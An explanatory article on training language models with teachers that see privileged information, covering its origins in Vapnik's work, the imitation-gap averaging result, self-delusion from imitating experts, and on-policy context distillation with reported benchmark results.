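# Training language models with teachers that see hidden information

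## What is a privileged-information teacher?

A language model is a program that reads the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After first training the model on general text, developers improve it on particular tasks, often using a teacher, which is another model or an ordinary program that writes, corrects or scores the text the model learns from. A privileged-information teacher sees something during training that the model being trained, the student, will not see in use, such as the answer to a problem, the hidden state of a game, or a record of what happened next. The use of such teachers has grown quickly. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) put the literature on just one version of the practice at more than two hundred works by August 2026.

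A simple example comes from ALFWorld, a text game set in a household. The player types commands such as "go to shelf 1", reads the game's replies, and has 30 steps to finish a task. In *Better than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) trained a small model to play it, with the larger model GPT-4o as the teacher. In one training game, the student has to find a cell phone and opens one drawer after another. The teacher has access to the game's hidden state, which shows that the phone is in desk 1. It rewrites the student's step as a move to the desk and justifies the move without revealing the phone's location, by saying that phones are often in desks and that checking desks is quicker than working through the drawers. The student trains on the rewritten step and later plays new games without the teacher.

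### Terms

The visible history, written *h*, is everything the student can see when it makes a choice: the task, its own earlier actions and the replies to them. Privileged information, written *c*, is whatever else the teacher sees. In the phone game, *h* ends with several drawers that didn't contain the phone, and *c* is the phone's location. A policy is a rule that turns what a player sees into probabilities for its next action. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. The student's policy is π<sub>S</sub>(a | h) and the teacher's is π<sub>T</sub>(a | h, c). A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from a policy.

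Supervised fine-tuning trains the student to make each token of a finished text more probable. In reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, the student instead makes its own attempts, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026) describes the common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples several attempts at one problem, gives each a reward of 1 or 0, subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If two attempts in eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so every token in the right attempts gets a weight of about +1.7 and every token in the wrong ones about −0.6. A correct step in a wrong attempt therefore gets the same negative weight as the mistake that ruined it. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, the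 weights are zero and the student learns nothing from the problem. Strictly speaking, the checker is also a privileged-information teacher, since it has the answer, but its only feedback is whether a whole attempt is right or wrong.

Reinforcement learning of this sort is on-policy, meaning that the student trains on its own rollouts. Supervised fine-tuning is usually off-policy, because some other policy wrote the text. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares the off-policy student to a chess beginner watching a grandmaster play excellent moves in positions the beginner will rarely reach. Once the student makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it is in a situation its training did not cover, and it can drift further off. A student in reinforcement learning plays its own games, but it has no coach and finds out only who won. On-policy distillation tries to combine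 the advantages of both by having the student play and a teacher grade every move. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, count even rollouts from an earlier version of the student as off-policy for the current one.

Grading every move requires some measure of how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

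$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S) = \sum_a \pi_T(a \mid h, c)\,\log \frac{\pi_T(a \mid h, c)}{\pi_S(a \mid h)}$$

The forward KL is the average logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for an action to the student's, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The reverse KL swaps the two policies, so it averages over the student's choices. Suppose the teacher splits its probability evenly between the desk and the side table, while the student goes to the desk 99 times in 100. With natural logarithms, the forward KL is 1.61 and the reverse KL is 0.64. The forward KL is large because the student rarely goes to the side table, which the teacher chooses half the time. The reverse KL is smaller because the student mostly goes to the desk, which is also a likely choice for the teacher. Training on forward KL therefore pushes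 a student to cover all of the teacher's options, while training on reverse KL lets it settle on one.

### What the teacher sees

A useful way to sort privileged information is to ask how the student could ever make up for not having it.

The final answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem itself, so a student who isn't shown it could in principle work it out. The teacher may see only that answer, a worked solution, or something in between. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed the teacher one of five things: the full reference solution (657 tokens on average), the name of a method (39), a framing of the problem that favours no method (25), the problem's category (18), or just the answer. They trained a separate student under each condition. On competition mathematics, students with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored within 0.2 points of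 each other whether their teacher saw just the answer or the full solution. With 1.7 billion parameters, the student whose teacher saw just the answer scored about 1.8 points lower. The answer-only condition had one training run per model size, so these small differences are weak evidence.

On logic puzzles, the choice of information mattered much more. *H$^2$SD* (2026) compares four kinds: error feedback from a checking program, the bare answer, another correct attempt by the student, and a worked solution from a stronger model. The worked solution gave the best accuracy on all three puzzles, but the order of the other three kinds varied by puzzle. Another correct attempt gave higher accuracy than error feedback on Sudoku (46.4% vs. 19.5%) but lower accuracy on Calcudoku, an arithmetic relative of Sudoku (22.7% vs. 39.8%). Together with the mathematics results, this suggests that no kind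 of privileged information is best for every task, and that more information does not reliably produce better results.

Environment state is different because the student can't work it out by thinking. The opening text of the phone game doesn't include the phone's location, so the student has to look for it. In an online shop, *c* might be the name of a product that satisfies the customer's request, and the student has to search for one.

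The teacher can also read a record of later events, which the student cannot see when it acts. *What and When to Distill* (2026) orders several such sources by how much they reveal, from the environment's reply to the current action, to the rest of the same trajectory, to a separate trajectory that reached the goal. For programming tasks, Hübotter and colleagues show the teacher the error message that the student's code produced. Robert and Qader explain that the teacher then rescores the code token by token, given what happened when it ran.

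A user's hidden wishes resemble environment state, except that the student can ask the user about them. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) simulates users whose state changes during a conversation. A teacher called an Oracle has access to that state and supervises an assistant that sees only the conversation.

The hidden information *c* can also be a standing prompt or rule, such as the instructions a company places before every conversation with its assistant. This kind of *c* can stay the same from one task to the next, so a student can in principle absorb it completely. Researchers use the term context distillation for training a model to behave without some text in its prompt as it does with that text. A student can't absorb a phone's location in this way, because the phone will be somewhere else in the next game.

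### What the teacher does

A privileged-information teacher can write examples for a student to learn from. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) wanted to learn from strong models whose makers reveal the actions but hide the reasoning. As a stand-in they used DeepSeek-chat-v3.1, an open model that shows its reasoning, so that they could compare their method with standard training on the full reasoning. They collected its successful runs on customer-service and travel-planning tasks, removed the reasoning, and turned the runs into three kinds of privileged information: the tool calls with their arguments, the tool names alone, and a short hint written by the model being trained. With one of these in its prompt, that model attempts the task and supplies its own reasoning. The same model then learns from those attempts without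 the privileged information. In early experiments, training the informed model first and then teaching its behaviour to the uninformed one worked less well. Smaller models don't automatically know how to use privileged information, and an informed model can start to behave in ways the uninformed one never would. Penaloza and colleagues therefore trained both roles at once in a single set of weights, with a KL penalty to keep their behaviour similar.

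A teacher can correct a student's attempts, as in the phone game. In Choudhury and Sodhi's method, the teacher receives the history, the student's stated reason and action, and the hidden state, and returns a better reason and action. The student is fine-tuned on these corrections and plays again, for several rounds. This training is only partly on-policy, because the histories come from the student's own play but the teacher writes the corrections.

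The teacher can also score tokens without writing anything. In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), Zhao and colleagues use one model as both student and teacher, so the teacher's only advantage is the extra information in its prompt. The student's prompt contains a problem, such as finding the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The teacher's prompt adds a reference solution (the derivative is 6x + 2, which gives 14) and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The student writes an attempt. At every position in that attempt, the model computes next-token probabilities under each prompt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

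Each token's score depends on what the student has already written, so a wrong answer can go unpenalized. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalized the phrases that led to the mistake but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the earlier text. This teacher was a larger model with no privileged information, but the same effect applies to teachers that have it.

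Finally, a teacher can filter data. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) starts from rollouts of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus on every training task and keeps one successful rollout per task and model. The filter uses the outcome of each attempt, which the model did not have during the attempt. These roles are easy to combine. In the same paper, a model turns a successful rollout into a hint for a later teacher. One type of hint pairs the success with a failed attempt by the student and lists what the student should have checked before acting.

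### Where the idea comes from

The name comes from work on much simpler learners than language models. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, developed "learning using privileged information" from a proposal that Vapnik had earlier published as learning using *hidden* information. Ordinary supervised learning uses pairs of a description *x* and a label *y*. Learning using privileged information uses triplets (*x*, *x\**, *y*), where *x\** is available only for the training examples. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of biopsy images, where *x* is the image, *y* says whether the tissue is cancerous, and *x\** is a pathologist's written report. The finished rule must work from the image alone, since a surgeon may have no time to consult a pathologist during an operation. The extra information could be quite imprecise.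 Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, summarizes an experiment on telling the digit 5 from the digit 8 in 10-by-10-pixel images, in which an expert's poetic descriptions of the training images were turned into 21 numbers for qualities such as "aggressiveness" and "stability".

The argument that a report can help a rule that will never receive one concerns the support vector machine, a method that separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. When no boundary separates the training examples cleanly, the method must also estimate a "slack" for each example, which is how far the example falls short of the margin. This adds ℓ unknowns for ℓ examples. If a teacher could supply the slacks, the bound on the excess error would shrink like 1/ℓ instead of 1/√ℓ. Vapnik and Izmailov illustrate the difference as 320 training examples against 100,000.

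No real teacher knows the slacks, but a pathologist's report gives clues about which images are hard. The method therefore fits two functions together, one that estimates slack from the report and one that classifies the image, and uses only the image classifier afterwards. The report influences training, but the student never has to reproduce it. Learning to estimate slack also requires examples, however, and in standard situations it proceeds at the slow rate. The gain depends on a good choice of privileged information. *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (Pechyony and Vapnik, 2010) gives conditions under which learning is much faster.

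Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, connected this to distillation, in which a small model learns to match the predictions of a larger one. Their generalized distillation has three steps:

1. Train a teacher to predict the label *y* from the privileged description *x\**.
2. Record the teacher's probabilities for each training example. These "soft labels" carry more than a bare yes or no, since they show which cases are close.
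3. Train a student to predict from *x* alone, using a weighted mix of the true labels and the soft labels.

If *x\** is the same as *x* and the student is the simpler model, this is ordinary distillation. If *x\** is richer than *x* and the teacher is the simpler model, it is Vapnik's setting. The weight in the last step lets the student fall back on the true labels when the teacher is poor. Lopez-Paz and colleagues also considered having the student predict the report from the image and then use its prediction, but thought this would often add needless difficulty, because writing a pathologist's report is probably harder than saying whether the tissue is cancerous. By their analysis, a teacher helps most when data are scarce and the privileged description makes the task simple enough to learn from few examples.

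Privileged-information training moved from labels to actions through robotics. *AHEAD* (2026) traces the privileged training of language-model agents to "learning by cheating", the 2019 work of Chen and colleagues on self-driving, in which the teacher had the simulator's full state and the learner had only its sensors. Actions change the problem because the student may be able to find the missing information itself. The student in the phone game can open another drawer, and whether it learns to do so depends on what its teacher showed it, whereas a biopsy classifier cannot get the pathologist's report and so loses nothing by never trying. A language model's output is also text that includes reasons, so privileged information can pass from the teacher's prompt into sentences that the student learns to write.

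### Two worries

Students may not learn to search for information that their teacher already has. A teacher that knows where the phone is never has to look for it, so a student that copies its moves closely enough learns to walk straight to one desk, even though the phone may be anywhere in the game. The same could happen with any action that is useful for the information it provides, such as running a test or asking the user a question. Choudhury and Sodhi therefore instruct their teacher not to give the location away.

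The other worry concerns reasoning. Zhao and colleagues built their method on the hypothesis that explaining a given answer is easier than producing one, so a model with the solution in its prompt is a plausible teacher for the same model without it. But an explanation that starts from the answer can leave out the false starts and checks that someone without the answer would need, and a student trained on enough of these explanations might learn to justify answers instead of working them out.

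## What does a student learn by imitating a teacher that sees more?

When the teacher's choice depends on something the student can't see, the student can at best learn how often the teacher makes each choice in situations that look the same to the student. In the phone game, suppose the phone is in the desk in half of the games that open a certain way and on the side table in the other half. A well-trained student will go to each place half the time, even though the teacher always knows where the phone is.

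### The average teacher

Take one visible history *h*. Several values of *c* may be compatible with it, and P(c | h) is the probability of each. The teacher has a separate distribution over actions for every *c*, while the student has to use a single distribution for all of them. Define the average teacher as

$$\bar\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_c P(c \mid h)\,\pi_T(a \mid h, c).$$

Now split the ratio inside the forward KL in two, writing π<sub>T</sub>/π<sub>S</sub> as (π<sub>T</sub>/π̄) × (π̄/π<sub>S</sub>). The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the student's average loss at *h* becomes

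$$\mathbb{E}_{c \mid h}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c \mid h}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \bar\pi)\big]}_{I(A;C \mid h)} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi_S).$$

Training can change only the last term, which reaches zero when the student matches the average teacher. The other term is the conditional mutual information between the teacher's action A and the hidden information C. It measures how much someone who already knows *h* would learn about *c* by watching the teacher act, and it is zero only if the teacher acts the same way for every *c* that fits *h*.

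Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove this result for OPSD. They add that the average teacher is at least as uncertain as the individual teachers are on average, so very confident teachers can produce an unsure student. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, had already proved the averaging result for agents that imitate an expert using cross-entropy, a loss that differs from forward KL only by an amount the student can't affect. Fine-tuning on text written by a teacher uses the same loss, so the result covers teachers that write examples as well as teachers that score tokens. Weihs and colleagues also introduced the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the two policies, but it is a convenient name for the performance the student loses as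 a result, too.

The theorem describes an idealized loss. As Robert and Qader explain, OPSD uses forward KL but caps the contribution of each vocabulary item. Hossain and colleagues found that the cap removed at least 94% of the positive part of the loss in their runs. When the teacher is much more confident in a token than the student is, the cap removes the direct upward push on that token. A student trained with OPSD may therefore differ noticeably from the average teacher.

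### A key in four drawers

In an invented game, a key is in one of four drawers, with equal probability. A note on the table shows which one, but reading it lowers the player's reward by 0.1. The player may open one drawer and gets a reward of 1 if the key is there.

The teacher knows where the key is, opens that drawer and earns 1. A student that reads the note first earns 0.9, the best possible without the teacher's knowledge. A student that imitates the teacher learns the average of four teachers, each of which opens a different drawer. It never reads the note, opens each drawer with probability 1/4, and earns 0.25 on average.

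The loss can't fall below ln 4, or about 1.39, even with more data. An observer with the student's view considers four drawers equally likely until the teacher's move reveals which one holds the key. The loss also ranks the students in the wrong order. A student that always reads the note gives zero probability to the teacher's action, so its forward KL is infinite, even though it earns more than three times as much as the perfect imitator.

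*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) uses a game with treasure behind one door and a tiger behind the other, in which the player can listen before choosing. The expert knows where the tiger is, so its demonstrations never include listening, and the imitator opens a door at random. In the Poisoned Doors game of Weihs and colleagues, one door has a combination lock and a certain reward of 1. Of the other doors, one has a reward of 2 and the rest have a reward of −2, and only the expert knows which is which. With four doors, an imitator loses 2/3 on average, when it could have earned 1 by learning the combination. Reinforcement learning afterwards may not fix this, because the student has to unlearn its habit of opening the unlocked doors and then find the whole combination by chance.

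If the drawer game allows retries and the teacher corrects the student's own attempts, the student learns to try each drawer at most once. For example, if the student opens drawer 1 and finds it empty, the key must be in one of the other three drawers, so the teacher's corrections average to a probability of 1/3 for each of those and zero for drawer 1. The student finds the key after 1, 2, 3 or 4 openings with equal probability, or 2.5 on average, while a player who doesn't remember past guesses needs 4 on average. The teacher's own demonstrations could not have taught the student to search this way, because they always end after one successful opening.

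Reading the note and then opening the right drawer always takes two steps, which is better still if all steps count equally. The teacher never corrects the student towards reading the note, because the teacher can always see where the key is. If the student happened to read the note, the teacher would correct it towards the drawer the note names. The student can therefore learn perfectly how to use the note, but not to go and read it. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) lists this inability to encourage purely information-gathering actions as the most notable documented failure of imitating privileged experts.

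### Reverse KL and the geometric mean

Reverse KL gives a different optimum. Averaged over *c*, the student's loss at *h* is

$$\sum_a \pi_S(a \mid h)\Big[\log \pi_S(a \mid h) - \sum_c P(c \mid h)\log \pi_T(a \mid h, c)\Big].$$

The inner sum is the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities:

$$G(a \mid h) = \prod_c \pi_T(a \mid h, c)^{P(c \mid h)}, \qquad Z = \sum_a G(a \mid h).$$

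The values of G generally add up to less than 1, so dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution. The loss equals D<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>S</sub> ‖ G/Z) − log Z, so the best student is G/Z. *Flux-OPD* (2026) gives this decomposition and calls −log Z the "conflict term". This term is the counterpart of the mutual-information floor and grows as the teachers disagree more. As *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) explains, a geometric mean is large only where every teacher gives the action a non-negligible probability, whereas a large probability from any one teacher is enough to make an arithmetic mean large.

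In the drawer game as described, every drawer has probability zero under three of the four teachers, so the reverse KL is infinite for every student that opens drawers, and there is no useful optimum. But language models give every option at least a little probability. Suppose each teacher gives 0.987 to its own drawer, 0.001 to each other drawer and 0.01 to reading the note. Under the arithmetic mean, the probability of reading stays at 1%. Under the geometric mean, each drawer gets 0.987<sup>1/4</sup> × 0.001<sup>3/4</sup> ≈ 0.0056 and reading gets 0.01, so the probability of reading is about 31% after normalization. With one try, a student that matches the geometric mean would earn roughly 0.45, compared with 0.26 for one that matches the arithmetic mean.

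That number depends heavily on small probabilities that were simply assumed:

| Own drawer | Each other drawer | Reading | Reading, arithmetic mean | Reading, geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.987 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1% | 31% |
| 0.9897 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1% | 71% |
| 0.969 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The increase also doesn't depend on the note being useful. If all four teachers gave 1% to tapping on the table instead, the geometric mean would raise tapping to 31% too. Reverse KL favours actions whose probability the teachers agree on, which will sometimes be looking for information and sometimes a waste of time.

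The same sensitivity can harm the student. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li et al., 2026) analyses a student with several teachers, which is mathematically the same as one teacher with several possible values of *c*. If a teacher with 90% of the weight gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, a student trained with forward KL will give it at least 0.89. Under reverse KL, another teacher with the remaining 10% can push the student's probability of the right answer arbitrarily close to zero by giving that answer a low enough probability.

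Di and colleagues also show that the formula for a single choice doesn't carry over directly to long texts. In a whole response, a token's optimal probability also depends on the continuations that follow it, and tokens with many diffuse continuations gain probability. In their example, the expert prefers the right first token 99 to 1, and the other teacher, with a tenth of the weight, chooses at random. The student's optimal probability for the right first token is about 98% if the response is one token long and about 85% if it is 40 tokens long.

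Training may also fail to reach the reverse-KL optimum. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) derives the gradient for each token and finds that reverse KL multiplies it by the student's probability for that token. Suppose a student in the drawer game opens each drawer equally often and reads the note one time in a million. With the teachers in the first row of the table, forward KL pushes the probability of reading up several hundred times as hard as reverse KL does, even though forward KL's final target is only 1%. Reverse KL's higher target would therefore barely help a student that almost never reads the note.

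### Mistaking a guess for evidence

Both averages use P(c | h), where the history *h* includes earlier actions. What those actions reveal about *c* depends on who chose them. If the teacher opened drawer 2, the key is there, but if a student opened drawer 2 at random, the choice gives no information about where the key is. A student trained only on the teacher's demonstrations learns to predict from histories in which every action was chosen by a teacher that knew *c*, but then has to act on histories that contain its own guesses.

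Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call the resulting error a delusion. Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and a model that imitates an expert who always knows which is which. The model doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert in its data always found one. The correct prediction is still 50%. In causal inference terms, the model *conditions* on its action, treating it as evidence about what caused it. It should instead treat the action as an *intervention*, which can affect what happens next but gives no evidence about what came before.

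A second example has five levers. The best lever pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which lever is best, and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. That failure should lower the probability that lever 3 is the best from 20% to about 8%. But if the model treats the pull as the expert's choice, the pull is six-to-one evidence for lever 3 and the failure is only three-to-one evidence against it, so the probability rises to 33% despite the failure.

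Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds with each method. When the model conditioned on its own actions, two of the three runs mostly repeated a wrong lever, and one of those two pulled lever 3 in 19 of its 20 rounds for a total of five payouts. When the model treated its actions as interventions, all three runs ended mostly on the best lever. Three short runs are only a demonstration, but the arithmetic above explains the difference.

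For a language model, the actions are its own earlier words. A person who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has usually seen the menu, so a model trained on human text can learn to treat its own invented menu as fact. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that goes back to offering cheeseburgers after the customer has twice corrected it to tacos. They expect the effect to be small when the conversation contains a lot of information about what the writer knew, and large when it contains little.

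A bigger model or more demonstrations won't remove this bias. Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to let the student choose an action, keep that action in the history, and train the student on what the expert would have done at the same point. The corrections in the drawer game with retries work like this, as does DAgger, a standard robotics algorithm in which an expert labels the situations the learner gets into. Recordings alone are not enough because they can't show what would have happened after the student departed from the recorded action. Ortega and colleagues regard learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

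*DAPD* (2026) describes a similar symptom in OPSD, a "privilege illusion" in which the student asserts an unsupported answer and builds a derivation as if the answer were known. The problem emerges as training proceeds and lowers performance. OPSD already trains on the student's own attempts, so confusion over who wrote the preceding text is probably not the main cause. Averaging may be enough to explain the problem. If every teacher states its answer without hesitation, the average teacher does too, but its answer may well be wrong.

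### When interaction lets the student catch up

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, worked out when a student that starts out ignorant can end up matching an informed expert. They consider hidden information that stays fixed for a whole episode. Writing *s* for the visible state, the student's belief about *c* after several steps is proportional to one of two products:

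$$P_{\text{off}}(c \mid h) \propto P(c)\prod_i \pi_T(a_i \mid s_i, c)\,P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, c)$$

$$P_{\text{on}}(c \mid h) \propto P(c)\prod_i P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, c)$$

The off-policy belief includes the expert's probability for every past action, and this factor is the mathematical form of the delusion. The on-policy belief omits it and is updated only on the results of those actions. Di and colleagues find the same distinction in pure text. The weight on each teacher changes with how well that teacher predicts the words so far when a teacher wrote them, but stays fixed when the student did.

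To catch up, the student must be able to infer the hidden information from a long enough history, well enough to predict what the expert would do, and it must be able to recover from early mistakes with little loss. If both conditions hold, the on-policy student's average loss per step is at most its eventual imitation error multiplied by the loss from recovering from one mistake, so the average loss goes to zero as the error does. For the off-policy student, the bound adds up errors over the whole episode. Swamy and colleagues prove that there are problems where the off-policy student does that badly, even though its error on the expert's own histories eventually goes to zero.

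In a test using a game with five levers over 2,000 steps, the student saw noisy feedback on whether each pull was right. The on-policy student matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. The off-policy student matched it under some noise levels, but under others it kept repeating its first random choice and was right one time in five. A small change in the noise could switch it between these outcomes. The off-policy student was less likely to get stuck when the expert was less reliable, because the expert's actions were then weaker evidence.

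The pattern also appeared on a simulated running robot with a hidden target speed. The student could see only whether its speed was above or below the target. A student trained by ordinary imitation did worse when given its last five steps as input, while one trained with DAgger did not decline sharply. These results come from four runs per method.

This result is encouraging for students that learn from corrections, but it doesn't help with the note. The guarantee concerns average reward as the episode grows ever longer, so a few wasted openings at the start don't affect it in the limit. A student with a single try has no chance to catch up later. The identification condition also has to hold under any policy the student might follow, so it doesn't cover information that arrives only if the student gives up some reward to get it.

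The on-policy imitator uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws a guess about *c* in proportion to the guess's probability and acts as the expert would if the guess were true. It therefore explores levers or drawers sensibly, because each is the right choice under some guess. But it never reads the note, because reading it is never the right choice for someone who knows where the key is.

### When the extra information does no harm

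If the history already reveals *c*, only one teacher fits it, so the average is that teacher and both loss floors are zero. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, formalize this as the "deterministic filter condition", under which the history determines the hidden state. They prove that under this condition, imitating a privileged expert works with data and computation that grow polynomially with problem size. They also show that imitation can miss near-optimal policies when observations are informative but don't determine the hidden state.

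Song and colleagues cover the cases in between. At each step, they take the probability that the student's best guess about the hidden state is wrong, averaged over histories. The average teacher loses at most twice the sum of these probabilities over the episode, where the total reward is at most 1. If the best guess is right 99% of the time at each of ten steps, the loss is at most 0.2. In the one-try drawer game, the best guess is wrong 75% of the time, so the bound is 1.5, which is too large to be useful. On simulated walking and running tasks, imitation became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as they added random noise to the motors. This fits their theory that unpredictable movement makes the hidden state harder to track.

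Privilege is also harmless when *c* never varies, as with a fixed system prompt, because there is only one teacher. *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* reports that OPSD worked for a fixed system prompt but failed on mathematics, where each problem has its own answer. The paper's explanation is that training on teachers with different answers moves the student towards their geometric mean, which is weaker than any of the teachers.

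For mathematics, that explanation is slightly incomplete. The average runs over the values of *c* that fit *h*, which includes the problem. Since a problem normally has one correct answer, a student able to work it out would have nothing to average over. Hossain and colleagues measured how far real students fall short of this. They cut off attempts by a model with 1.7 billion parameters partway through and let the model continue, with or without the reference solution in its prompt. When the original attempt had ended correctly, the model reached the right answer 99% of the time with the solution and 95% without it. When the original attempt had failed, the figures were 77% and 37%. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the figures on failed attempts were closer, at 67% and 50%. The solution therefore helped the teacher most on attempts where the student was least able to imitate it, and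 was nearly redundant where the student was already on course.

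## When can a model absorb instructions it used to need in its prompt?

A company that places the same two pages of instructions before every conversation pays to process them every time. Context distillation removes that cost by training the model to follow the instructions without seeing them. This works well when the instructions never change. If they change from one input to the next, the model can absorb them only if something it still sees determines which instructions apply.

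### Training without the prompt

The original, off-policy procedure is short:

1. Collect inputs of the kind the model will meet in use, such as customers' questions. They don't need answers.
2. Put the instructions *c* before each input and have the model write a response, recording its probabilities for each token.
3. Remove the instructions and train the model to reproduce those probabilities.

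Write *x* for the input, *y* for the response, and *h<sub>t</sub>* for the input plus the response's first *t* − 1 tokens. The loss is the forward KL, summed over the teacher's response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, c)} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid h_t, c)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)$$

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used this kind of loss on a 4,600-word prompt made of 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant. This helped more than fine-tuning the model on the conversations. They argue that fine-tuning helped less because it changes what text the model predicts in general, which is risky with so few examples.

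*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) generalized the method by letting developers choose what the teacher and student each see and which part of the teacher's output the student must reproduce. In one test, the teacher saw a task description with four examples, and the student saw only the raw input. On ten language tasks, the student's average score for overlap with reference answers rose from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. In another test, the teacher added numbers step by step, and the student trained only on the final answers. The student's accuracy at adding eight-digit numbers without writing out the steps rose from 0% to 95%.

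In the on-policy version, the student writes the response without the instructions and the teacher scores it with them. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, use the reverse KL:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S(\cdot \mid x)} \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid h_t, c)\big)$$

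They tested it on a system prompt for answering medical questions, with these accuracies on 500 held-out questions:

| Model | No prompt | With prompt | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |

Every student beat the prompted model it was imitating, which is surprising if it learned only the prompt's instructions. The students trained on questions from the same dataset as the test, which may have raised their scores regardless of the prompt. Comparing the two kinds of distillation is more informative, but for Llama-3.1-8B the gap between them is smaller than the standard error of a score on 500 questions, which is about two points.

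Freezing the teacher also improved results. With a smaller Qwen model on the medical prompt, accuracy was 56.8% with a frozen teacher and 50.0% when the teacher's weights changed along with the student's. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the figures were 53.9% and 18.8%. When the teacher and student share weights, every update to the student also changes the outputs it is trained to match.

### Shared rules and single answers

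In *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues succeeded with a fixed system prompt but failed on mathematics. They attribute the difference to the privileged information, which is a rule shared by all inputs in the first case and an answer specific to one input in the second. OPSD also worked for conversational style, where the rule is again shared. On the CharacterBench and EmotionBench tests, it converged faster than the reinforcement learning methods GRPO and PPO, given the same number of samples. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (2026) also finds that, on reasoning tasks, reported gains from teachers that see correct answers or feedback don't consistently carry over to unseen problems.

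Mathematics also differs from style in other ways, so the failure on mathematics may have several causes. Zhu and colleagues describe two problems that don't involve hidden answers. First, a teacher may be bad at continuing the student's text. One 14-billion-parameter teacher scored 62.1% on a set of graduate-level science questions when working alone, but 46.0% when continuing from the student's partial answers. Second, the common shortcut of computing the reverse KL over only the student's most likely tokens is biased. It leaves an extra term in the gradient, so training directly raises a token's probability only if the teacher's probability is more than *e* (about 2.7) times the student's. In one run using the top 20 tokens, the student was writing "maybe" over and over by step 1,000.

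Ye and colleagues kept the subject fixed and varied the information. They had an 8-billion-parameter model solve mathematics problems. For new problems, they added to its prompt either its raw attempts or general lessons it had drawn from them, such as "modular arithmetic often reveals periodicity". The raw attempts lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 70.5%, while the lessons raised it to 77.4%. After distillation, the student reached 79.7% without the lessons in its prompt. So a model can absorb useful information about mathematics when it applies to many problems. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because they kept the checkpoint with the best test score. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to experience a model accumulates after deployment.

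### A new demonstration for every question

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, got good results from a teacher whose prompt changes with every question. The teacher sees a correct response to the current question, labelled as an example, and an instruction to write its own response. The student sees only the question and trains on its own attempts. The tasks were university-level chemistry, medical questions, and tool use, in which the model reads descriptions of software tools and must make the right call for a user's request. Before training, the model was right 42% of the time on tool use, and 100% of the time when its prompt included the correct response.

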